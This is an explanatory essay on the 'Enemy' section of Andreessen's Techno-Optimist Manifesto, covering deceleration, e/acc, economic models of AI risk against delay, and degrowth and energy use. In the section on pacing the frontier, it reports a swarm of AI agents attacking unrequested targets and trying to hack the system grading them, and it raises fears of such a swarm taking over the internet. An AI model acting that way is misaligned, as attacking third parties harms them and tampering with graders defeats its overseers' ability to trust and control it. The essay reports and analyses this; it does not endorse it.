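# The "Enemy" section of Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto: deceleration, degrowth and depopulation

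## What "The Enemy" says

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, published on 16 October 2023. He argues that technology driven by free markets is the main source of human progress and that people should speed it up, a view he calls techno-optimism. In a section near the end, headed "The Enemy", he lists the ideas he thinks have held technology back. One sentence groups "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" together. People usually debate these separately, asking whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence, whether rich countries should shrink their economies, and whether a falling population is a problem.

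Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, at the University of Illinois, and then co-founded Netscape, an early internet company that built its business on the browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies, including AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the subject. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (summer 2023), the interviewer teased him about investors who talk up their own holdings. Andreessen replied that regulators oversee his firm as an investment adviser and that he avoids mentioning specific companies where he can.

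In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, a16z posted Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which Shin (2023) described in Fortune as a 7,000-word manifesto. Andreessen discussed five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take the jobs, widen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the fifth, which he proposed to handle with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. Much of the essay is about the people who raise the alarm. He called the public mood a moral panic and sorted its promoters into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. (The names come from US Prohibition, which was supported by Baptists who thought drink evil and by smugglers who would make money once it was illegal.) He also wrote that he had seen the "trust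 and safety" wars over social media up close, and that the same demands for restriction were now moving to AI. In the manifesto, he extended his subject from AI to technology in general, and wrote of a sixty-year campaign rather than a single panic.

The later text reads like a creed, with "We believe" occurring more than a hundred times. It has fifteen parts, made up mostly of one-sentence paragraphs. The parts on technology, markets, intelligence, energy and abundance make the economic argument. "The Enemy" is the thirteenth part, followed by a short piece on the future and a list of 56 "patron saints", which Andreessen offers in place of notes and citations. The list begins with two pseudonymous accounts from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible.

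### The section in order

Andreessen opens by saying that he and his fellow techno-optimists have enemies, which are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". The rest of the section depends on his next claim, that society has faced a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, "against technology and against life".

Andreessen said more about who runs it in an interview with the policy writer James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He named the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians and some executives of big companies, who he thinks all tell people who build things that they are wicked for trying. His complaint is with elites. He said that ordinary people like technology and show it by what they buy, but that elites set policy, decide what the media carry and can stop progress.

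In the manifesto the campaign has no named members. It has twelve names, which Andreessen gives without defining them:

- "Existential risk": a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.
- "Sustainability": meeting the needs of the present without using up what later generations will need.
- "ESG": environmental, social and governance, the three headings under which investors grade companies on more than their accounts.
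- "Sustainable Development Goals": the United Nations' seventeen aims for 2030, among them an end to poverty and hunger.
- "Social responsibility": the idea that a company owes society something beyond profit and obedience to the law.
- "Stakeholder capitalism": the view that managers should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders.
- "Precautionary Principle": the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm; stronger versions make the innovator prove safety first.
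- "Trust and safety": the work, inside online companies, of preventing fraud, abuse and harmful content.
- "Tech ethics": the study of what engineers and technology companies ought to build, and how.
- "Risk management": the routine business of finding out what could go wrong in an organisation and making it less likely or less costly.
- "De-growth": a school of thought that wants rich countries to plan a reduction in their use of energy and materials while protecting wellbeing.
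- "The limits of growth": the thesis that a finite planet cannot support endless growth in population and production.

Andreessen writes that the twelve rest on "zombie ideas", old ideas that persist, many of which come from communism. He told Pethokoukis that the same mentality goes back 100 to 140 years, through communism and Fabianism, the British movement for gradual socialism.

A series of sentences follows, each beginning "Our enemy is". Andreessen starts with stagnation, then lists hostility to merit and ambition, "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism", bureaucracy, and "vetocracy", a system in which so many parties hold a veto that nothing gets done. He also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (an industry's control over its own regulator), so the enemy includes some businesses. Next come institutions that were once vital and now block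 progress to stay relevant, and the "ivory tower" of credentialed experts with their "luxury beliefs". Andreessen takes that last phrase from the writer Robert Henderson. In StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), a transcript of a podcast the two partners recorded in October 2023, he explains it as a mistaken view about how to order society, held by someone comfortable enough to escape the damage it would do to others.

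After a sentence against speech control and thought control, Andreessen names three visions of a perfected society. One is Thomas More's *Utopia*. Another is the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's "Universal and Homogeneous State", a single world state in which all citizens have equal recognition. The third, the "Unconstrained Vision", is the economist Thomas Sowell's term for the belief that people can remake society and even human nature. Sowell contrasts it with the constrained vision, which holds that people are flawed and aims only for marginal improvements. Andreessen says he holds the constrained vision. In the Stratechery interview he described predictions of AI catastrophe as unconstrained, an inverted form of utopianism. That helps explain why he lists "existential risk" alongside schemes for a better world.

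Andreessen then devotes a paragraph to the Precautionary Principle. He writes that it would have stopped nearly all progress since the taming of fire, that it was invented to block civilian nuclear power, and that it is "deeply immoral".

Andreessen next lists deceleration, de-growth and depopulation, which he together calls a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death" that he says is fashionable among elites. Deceleration here means deliberately slowing a technology, above all AI, and e/acc supporters mock anyone who favours it as a "decel". Depopulation means a lasting fall in the number of people.

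### The Last Man and ressentiment

The final enemy is the last man, a character from *Thus Spake Zarathustra* by the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). In the prologue, the hermit Zarathustra comes down from his mountain to a market town, where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them that man is something to surpass and that their goal should be a higher being, the Superman. They laugh, so he tries to sting their pride by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last man, who no longer wants anything beyond himself.

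Nietzsche's Zarathustra describes the last man as comfortable and careful. The last man works to pass the time, finds both wealth and poverty too much trouble, wants what everyone else wants, and believes he has discovered happiness. He asks what love is, or longing, or a star, and blinks. Andreessen quotes most of this speech but cuts a few lines, including one about taking "a little poison now and then" for pleasant dreams. He stops before the crowd's reply, in which they shout for Zarathustra to make them into last men and tell him he can keep the Superman.

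After listing doctrines, institutions and policies, Andreessen uses the Last Man to show the kind of life he thinks they lead to. The Last Man also gives him a second ground for complaint. Elsewhere in the manifesto, stagnation is bad because it makes people poor and finally kills them. The Last Man is neither poor nor dying, and by his own account he is happy. Andreessen objects to him because he has stopped striving, so a society could be safe and well fed and still be the enemy. "Our enemy is… that," he writes, and "We aspire to be… not that." He makes a similar objection to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals". In the podcast he pictured a man with every comfort and no need to work, who spends twelve hours a day on the couch with Netflix, and called this "the existence of a cow".

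He then writes that the people who hold these ideas have fallen captive to them and suffer from *ressentiment*, the French word for resentment. Nietzsche made it a technical term in his account of where modern morality came from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* explains. In this account, the strong and privileged of the ancient world called their own qualities good and looked down on everyone else's. The people they oppressed could not strike back, and their hatred led them to invent a morality of kindness and equality as revenge. They first came up with the idea of "evil" to condemn the strong, and only afterwards a new idea of "good", meaning concern for others.

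In "The Enemy", Andreessen uses Nietzsche's concept of ressentiment to explain why people hold the twelve ideas. Most of the ideas have moral or protective names, such as responsibility, ethics, safety and sustainability. Andreessen follows Nietzsche in tracing such language to resentment rather than concern for others. He writes that resentment, bitterness and rage cause these people to hold "mistaken values" that harm them and those they care about. Nietzsche found ressentiment among the powerless, whereas Andreessen's main targets are elites.

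Andreessen treats the people who hold these ideas as sufferers, so he ends by promising to explain that their fears are unfounded and to help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". He then says "the water is warm" and invites everyone to join the techno-optimists.

### The argument behind the list

"The Enemy" contains little argument of its own. Andreessen has made the case earlier, in the parts on technology, intelligence, energy and abundance, and it comes down to five premises:

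1. Growth is the source of everything good. A society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking, where one person's gain must be another's loss, and from there into internal conflict, collapse and death.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology.
3. Only technology can supply growth for ever. Developed countries are already losing population, and the use of resources runs into physical and political limits.
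4. Intelligence and energy drive technology. Intelligence supplies the ideas, energy supplies the power to carry them out, and AI adds to the stock of intelligence.
5. More people bring more ideas. Andreessen takes this from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource".

If all five claims are true, anything that slows technology, cuts the energy supply or shrinks the population also reduces growth and, with it, everything good.

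The manifesto's second premise lists population as one of the sources of growth, and the part on abundance also treats a larger population as a benefit of abundance. It argues that technology makes goods plentiful, which allows a much larger population, which then produces more technology. Andreessen includes energy in this cycle, writing, "The more energy we have, the more people we can have," and he wants vastly more of both.

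This circle makes three separate proposals look like one enemy. On these premises, a government that slows AI gives up intelligence, and so future energy and goods. A planned cut in energy and materials would leave less to build with and support fewer people. Fewer people would have fewer ideas, which slows technology again. Someone might support only one of these policies, for reasons unrelated to the other two, but in Andreessen's scheme that person still sets back every part of the circle. In his sentence, "fewer people" corresponds to depopulation and "less energy" to de-growth. "More suffering and death" could describe the result of all three, but it fits deceleration especially well, since he has already written that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

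The word "wish" adds a claim about motive. The five premises are about effects, and can at most establish that these policies would cause suffering, whatever their supporters intend. Showing that the supporters wish for the suffering takes another premise, either that they foresee the harm and want it or that some hostility to life drives them. The charge of ressentiment comes closest to supplying one. Andreessen put the thought more directly to Pethokoukis when he said that the belief that civilisational progress is "fundamentally evil" is at the heart of the elite outlook.

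Andreessen also explains his opponents' motives in other ways. His June essay describes sincere Baptists and self-interested Bootleggers, and he told Pethokoukis that some critics of AI merely repeat what they think the smart people are saying. In "The Enemy", a few lines after the nihilistic wish, he describes the same people as captives whose fears are unwarranted, which suggests a different motive, since people who fear a disaster usually hope to avoid it.

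## Deceleration: the "decel" label and the argument over slowing AI

Andreessen writes "deceleration" in the manifesto and never uses the e/acc insult "decel", but both words come from the same circle. The earliest known trace of e/acc is a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. Two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, are the first two names on Andreessen's list of patron saints. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that @BasedBeffJezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

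The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about extinction from AI. Who first wrote "decel" is unclear, but the word spread with e/acc during 2023, when Andreessen and other well-known investors added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. That December, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against the movement's attitude to AI.

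E/acc supporters call many of the same people "doomers," but the two words mean different things. A doomer expects AI to cause a catastrophe, while a decel wants AI to slow down. Someone who worries only about jobs can be a decel without being a doomer, and a doomer who thinks slowing AI is hopeless may not ask for it. E/acc supporters also apply "decel" to advocates of degrowth, whose main concern is the environment. They use the label to group people by what they want to slow, whatever their reasons, much as Andreessen does in his sentence.

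Andreessen and e/acc disagree about the place of humans. Verdon and his co-founders start from a physics theory that life arises because it helps spread energy out. They conclude that civilisation should use as much energy as it can and carry intelligence into space, and some in the movement accept that AI may replace humans as the dominant species. Andreessen also wants people to use more energy, but he writes that they will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". In his June essay he called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control.

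### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, are "a form of murder". His case against slowing AI rests on these two sentences, which Fortune (2023) quoted in full the day after the manifesto appeared.

The argument against slowing AI is strongest in medicine. If AI speeds up the search for cures, every year of delay means another year of deaths from diseases that doctors could have been treating. Some people who now want to slow AI take this argument seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

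The word "murder" is harder to defend, because a regulator who requires trials before a drug goes on sale may cause deaths through delay but does not intend them, and the trials also prevent deaths from bad drugs. If we count deaths from delay against people who slow AI, we must also count deaths from haste against people who speed it up. The Fortune writer made this point by asking about the lives that AI could end, and also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in science and medicine. 404 Media described Andreessen's target as AI regulation, but his sentence covers only slowing AI, and a rule can make AI safer without slowing it.

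About 60 million people die each year. If getting AI a year sooner would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people alive. By this rough estimate, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by about 0.07 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.93%. Even if AI could have prevented every death that year, the risk would need to fall by only 0.73 percentage points.

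This sum counts lives, not years of life. Counting years would favour delay, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. (If AI could cure ageing, though, the old would have much more to lose by waiting.) Including everyone who might be born later would favour delay much more strongly. However, the sum also assumes that delay reduces the risk. If careful developers slow down and careless ones carry on, the 6 million deaths might bring no reduction in risk.

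### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones analyzes the trade-off more formally in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. An annual risk of 2% is then equivalent to losing 12% of consumption (2% times six), which is more than the 10% gain, so society should stop using AI at once. A 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6%, so it is worth continuing. Jones chose both risk figures purely for illustration.

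As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with further consumption, so at some point even the 1% risk is too high. The timing depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (economists call this log utility), society should use the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer, but only after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%.

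Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in exchange for different benefits.

| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
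| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At coefficients of 2 and 3, which are closer to what economists usually assume, wealth alone justifies very little risk. Even infinite consumption would barely change this, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit anyone. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. Andreessen argues mostly from growth in his manifesto, but if Jones is right, the argument about preventable deaths is a better one against slowing AI.

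Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would think the extinction risk much worse.

### When to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of extinction from AI, later considered how long to wait before developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He asks what would be best for people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

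He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old with it, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

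Few people in this debate want "never". Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to Bostrom to want superintelligence eventually. His timing model is more useful here. In that model safety research lowers the risk each year, while people go on dying as they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best delays, among them these:

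| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 10% of its level each year | Risk falls by 50% of its level each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, when the risk is 20%, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. That is more than 25 times the break-even figure in the rough calculation above, partly because he assumes superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, while that calculation used a tenth. He also converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. This is more than three times the share of the world's population that actually dies in a year, so it exaggerates the harm from a short delay.

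Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he would often move quickly to that point and then wait, usually for some months or a few years, before full deployment. A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A pause could also drive the work to less scrupulous developers, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden leap in capability. Bostrom sets future generations aside and does not offer the paper as a policy recommendation, so it only partly supports Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration".

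### Optimists who disagree

Some of Andreessen's critics share most of his hopes for technology. One is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply published six weeks after the manifesto, he agrees that delaying technology in general by even a decade does very great harm. He points to the rise in life expectancy over the past century, which far outweighs the deaths from two world wars.

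But Buterin thinks direction matters as well as speed. In his view, some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, and some protect people from the harm other technologies can do. He does not expect the pursuit of profit alone to select these. He would speed up defensive technologies, such as protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and be uniquely careful with AI. He calls this "d/acc", with the "d" standing for defensive, decentralised or differential. The label "decel" does not fit this view because it implies a single speed for all technology, when someone can want vaccines sooner and the most powerful AI models later.

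Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen, answered the June essay in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He agreed that people exaggerate the danger from misinformation and inequality, and that careless regulation would probably do more harm than good. But he objected that Andreessen does not address the possibility that developers will fail to control AI as it reaches and surpasses human ability. Any estimate of the value of delay depends on how likely that failure is. Calling the possibility a category error amounts to putting the risk at zero, in which case no delay could be worthwhile.

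### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack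 the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

The incident is awkward for Andreessen's argument in the June essay, because the agents did not need to be alive or to hate anyone to do things their owners had not asked for. It shows that people can own an AI system without controlling it, though it does not show that AI will kill everyone.

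Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

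Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability, without halting training. That is close to some of Bostrom's delays, provided that the safety research goes quickly. Amodei expects it to, describing current models as a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. He and Bostrom differ mainly over whether the period of fast learning has already begun.

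OpenAI head Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and would bring in evaluators too. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quoted the reply and remarked that Altman and Amodei rarely agree. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed the general direction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed slowing down. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down but stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, rather than on government approval.

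Under the e/acc definition, Amodei and Altman are now decels, even though they run two of the companies that have done most to speed up AI, and Amodei expects it to bring abundance and cure most major diseases. If the word covers them, it no longer implies a dislike of technology, and Andreessen's "nihilistic wish" for suffering and death does not describe them. Some people who worry more about AI think Amodei is too hopeful. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

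### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

A more damaging charge is that the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. Limits on progress make it harder for anyone to overtake them, and safety rules cost a small newcomer proportionally more than a large company. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says "frontier" is a word that "functions like a moat". *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) points to a different commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

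Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most detailed version of the charge. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all the proposals would benefit it. In Andreessen's terms, Amodei would be both a Baptist and a Bootlegger. Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. He writes that banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments make them, whereas evaluators invited in by a company lack that backing. He also expects evaluators who earn much less than the company's staff to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

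The second step of Amodei's plan also raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree to limit their products can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

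A reasonable answer to part of the charge is that Altman and Musk would have little reason to back a plan whose main effect was to keep Anthropic ahead of them, although all the large companies might gain at the expense of newcomers. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

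A law of that kind would answer Karpf's objection that Anthropic can drop its promises whenever they become inconvenient, but not his objection that the industry should not be shaping its own rules. He opposes letting Amodei and his competitors decide how fast AI should go, and wants regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act more aggressively. His position is very different from Andreessen's, though both men are suspicious of companies that ask to be regulated.

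## Degrowth and depopulation: who wants less energy and fewer people?

Andreessen is right that degrowth writers want people in rich countries to use less energy. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist and one of the best-known degrowth writers, wants this reduction to be planned and to lessen inequality, and says it differs fundamentally from a recession. In *Defining degrowth*, Timothée Parrique (2025) compared 115 definitions and proposed one that also requires the planning to be democratic.

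Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025), in *Post-growth*, a review for The Lancet Planetary Health, expect GDP to fall as resource use falls, but lower GDP is not their goal. They would cut the least necessary and most damaging production and expand basic services such as health care. They would use shorter working hours, a job guarantee and wealth taxes to keep people in work and limit inequality. They think poor countries should produce more where they need to.

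These writers aren't calling for suffering. Andreessen has better grounds for calling them opponents of free markets, since Kallis and colleagues describe degrowth as the most openly anti-capitalist branch of their field. A policy can also cause suffering its supporters never wanted, so it matters what would happen if a country tried it.

### The Limits to Growth

One of Andreessen's twelve names is "the limits of growth", evidently a reference to *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the report for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. That year the French philosopher André Gorz used the word *décroissance*. French activists revived it in the early 2000s, and the English translation, "degrowth", spread after a conference in Paris in 2008.

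The MIT team fitted a computer model, World3, to data from 1900 to 1970 and ran it forward to 2100. In the "standard run", in which people carry on as before, a growing share of industrial output goes to obtaining resources as they become scarcer, until industry collapses, followed by services, the food supply and the population. Doubling the stock of resources only delays the collapse, which then comes from pollution. There is no collapse in a run where families average two children and investment only replaces worn-out machinery. The team concluded that growth would probably end in a sudden decline within a hundred years, but that people could choose stability instead.

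Many economists replied that scarcity raises prices and people then find substitutes. Falling commodity prices in the 1980s and 1990s seemed to prove them right. Kallis and colleagues answer that the standard run shows no shortages before the 2010s, and that real prices have risen since about 2001, with metals reaching their highest level in more than 60 years by 2022. They also find that the world has tracked the doubled-resources run most closely. That is weak support for the forecast, because a model can match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about the collapse it predicts. They make a similar point and call the debate unsettled. Kallis and Hickel's summary of the same review, *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, goes further, describing "increasing evidence confirming" the hypothesis.

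Andreessen accepts part of this, since he too writes that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits". His disagreement with degrowth writers is over whether technology can cut resource use faster than growth increases it.

Several rich countries, including Sweden, have grown their economies without using more energy, even after counting the energy used to make their imports, according to Our World in Data's *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use* (2021). Kallis and colleagues accept that some have also cut their carbon emissions while growing. But they find no lasting fall in the use of materials alongside growth, and they think emissions are falling too slowly. They calculate that Britain would have to cut its emissions by 10% a year and Sweden by 12%, about twice what each has promised. Those figures depend on what counts as a fair share of the world's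 remaining emissions.

### Does less energy mean more suffering?

Andreessen writes that without energy "we have darkness, starvation, and pain". For the poorest people this is almost literally true. About 655 million people have no electricity, according to ESMAP's *Tracking SDG7*, a report on progress towards the UN's energy goal. The World Bank (2026) estimates that two billion people lack clean cooking fuels and that household smoke causes about 3 million deaths a year.

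Energy use also rises with income. Todd Moss, in *Killer graphic shows why high-income low-energy countries don’t exist*, points out that no country has become rich without using a lot of electricity. Romania used the least of any high-income country, at 2,845 kilowatt-hours a person, while no low-income country used more than 500. The Energy for Growth Hub accepts in *Watch Countries Climb the Energy Ladder* (2024) that causality runs both ways, since richer people also buy more appliances. And Romania uses less than a quarter as much electricity per person as the United States, so the pattern is little evidence that Americans need all the electricity they use.

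For *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Rob Jackson of Stanford University and his colleagues used data from up to 140 countries to find the best result any country had achieved at each level of energy use. They did this for nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness. On eight of them, the best results levelled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year. (A gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol.) The world average in 2018 was 79 GJ and the American average was 284 GJ, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022).

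The study shows what the best-performing countries achieve, which is more than a typical country achieves with the same energy. These countries include Cuba, Sri Lanka and Malta, which can use vaccines and machines developed in higher-energy economies. Some of the measures also have a maximum, so they must level off. Access to sanitation, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Other researchers put "enough" higher. *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, a review of 18 studies, gives a range of 60 to 221 GJ per person, with a mean of 132. The American average is above the top of that range, but giving everyone on Earth 132 GJ would take two-thirds more energy than the world used in 2018.

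In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues listed what people need for a decent life and added up the energy it would take to provide it with the most efficient technology available. The total was 15.3 GJ a person. This is final energy, the amount that reaches the user, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above, which include losses in power stations. At that level, about 10 billion people in 2050 would use over 60% less energy than the world uses now.

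Each person would have 15 square metres of living space, 50 litres of water a day and four kilograms of new clothes a year. A household of four would share one fridge-freezer and one laptop. There would be hospitals, schools, good public transport, and limited driving and flying. This would be a great improvement for billions of people and a steep cut for most Americans.

It would also require replacing almost every building in the world. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assumed smaller households, more space, more meat and less advanced technology, the figure rose to about 40 GJ, and the total was roughly what the world was already using. Inequality would add more, as Millward-Hopkins later estimated in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*.

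"Less energy means more suffering" is therefore true of poor countries, where degrowth writers also want energy use to rise, but doubtful for the United States. Even so, a government could know that people could live well on less energy without knowing how to bring that about.

### Can a rich economy shrink safely?

Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that recessions make people unhappy and put them out of work. Their case that a planned reduction would be different relies largely on two computer models, one of Canada and one of France. In these models, shorter working hours share out the remaining work, and transfers or a job guarantee reduce inequality. Emissions fall much further than in the growth scenarios. Public debt rises, though not to a level the modellers consider unsustainable.

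No government has tried this, so the modellers cannot check their results against experience. Kallis and colleagues concede that researchers know little about the politics of such a change. They also warn that poor countries could suffer if rich ones bought fewer of their exports, a serious problem for a programme that promises to help the poor.

Two economists, Savin and van den Bergh, give the harshest assessment in *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024). They reviewed 561 studies with "degrowth" or "postgrowth" in the title and classed almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a mathematical model, and 54 others analysed data. Many of the data studies were small or looked at unusual places, such as an ecovillage of about 30 people in Missouri and squatters in the hills above Barcelona. Hardly any examined whether voters would accept degrowth policies. Savin and van den Bergh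 think a strict cap on emissions would work better, because it limits the damage directly, whether or not the economy shrinks as a result.

Parrique (2024) reports in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh* that Kallis called this "a bad-faith hit piece". Parrique himself first objects to how Savin and van den Bergh chose their sample, and he has a point. They searched only titles, which excluded the French model described above, as they note, and would also have excluded the paper by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. A wider search would have found more analysis, but not a country that had tried degrowth. The Lancet review covers more ground, but its nine authors describe themselves as leaders of the field, and they chose which studies to include.

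### A thousand times more energy

Andreessen wants the opposite. He would raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have", then increase "our" energy 1,000 times, then everyone else's. If "we" means Americans, the first step would have 8.2 billion people using about 280 GJ each a year, or 2.3 trillion GJ in total. That is a constant 73 terawatts (TW), compared with the roughly 174,000 TW that the Earth receives from the Sun.

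| Energy use | Total (TW) | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| World average in 2018, for 8.2 billion people | 20 | 0.01% |
| American level for everyone | 73 | 0.04% |
| 10 times the American level | 730 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times the American level | 73,000 | 42% |
| The same for 50 billion people | 440,000 | 260% |

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nuclear fission and fusion, the sources Andreessen favours, emit no carbon dioxide but still produce heat. The Earth would have to become more than 30°C hotter to radiate away an extra 73,000 TW. Solar panels would add less heat, but even perfect ones would need about three-quarters of all the sunlight that gets through the atmosphere to supply that much power.

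Andreessen sets no date and expects people to settle other planets, so he may not mean all this energy to be used on Earth. He may not mean the number literally either. If everyone used ten times as much energy as Americans do, waste heat would warm the planet by about one degree, so energy use could grow a lot before heat became a problem. Jackson, however, thinks that supplying everyone with even the American level from renewables would take so much land and material that the consequences could be catastrophic. But Andreessen also writes that people should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", which is impossible on one planet.

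The only alternative Andreessen presents is to close the gap between rich and poor countries by "massively reducing energy production, making everyone worse off". In *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation and high human well-being* (2026), the degrowth writers Slameršak, Fisch-Romito and colleagues also want rich and poor countries to converge, but the people with the least energy would get more of it.

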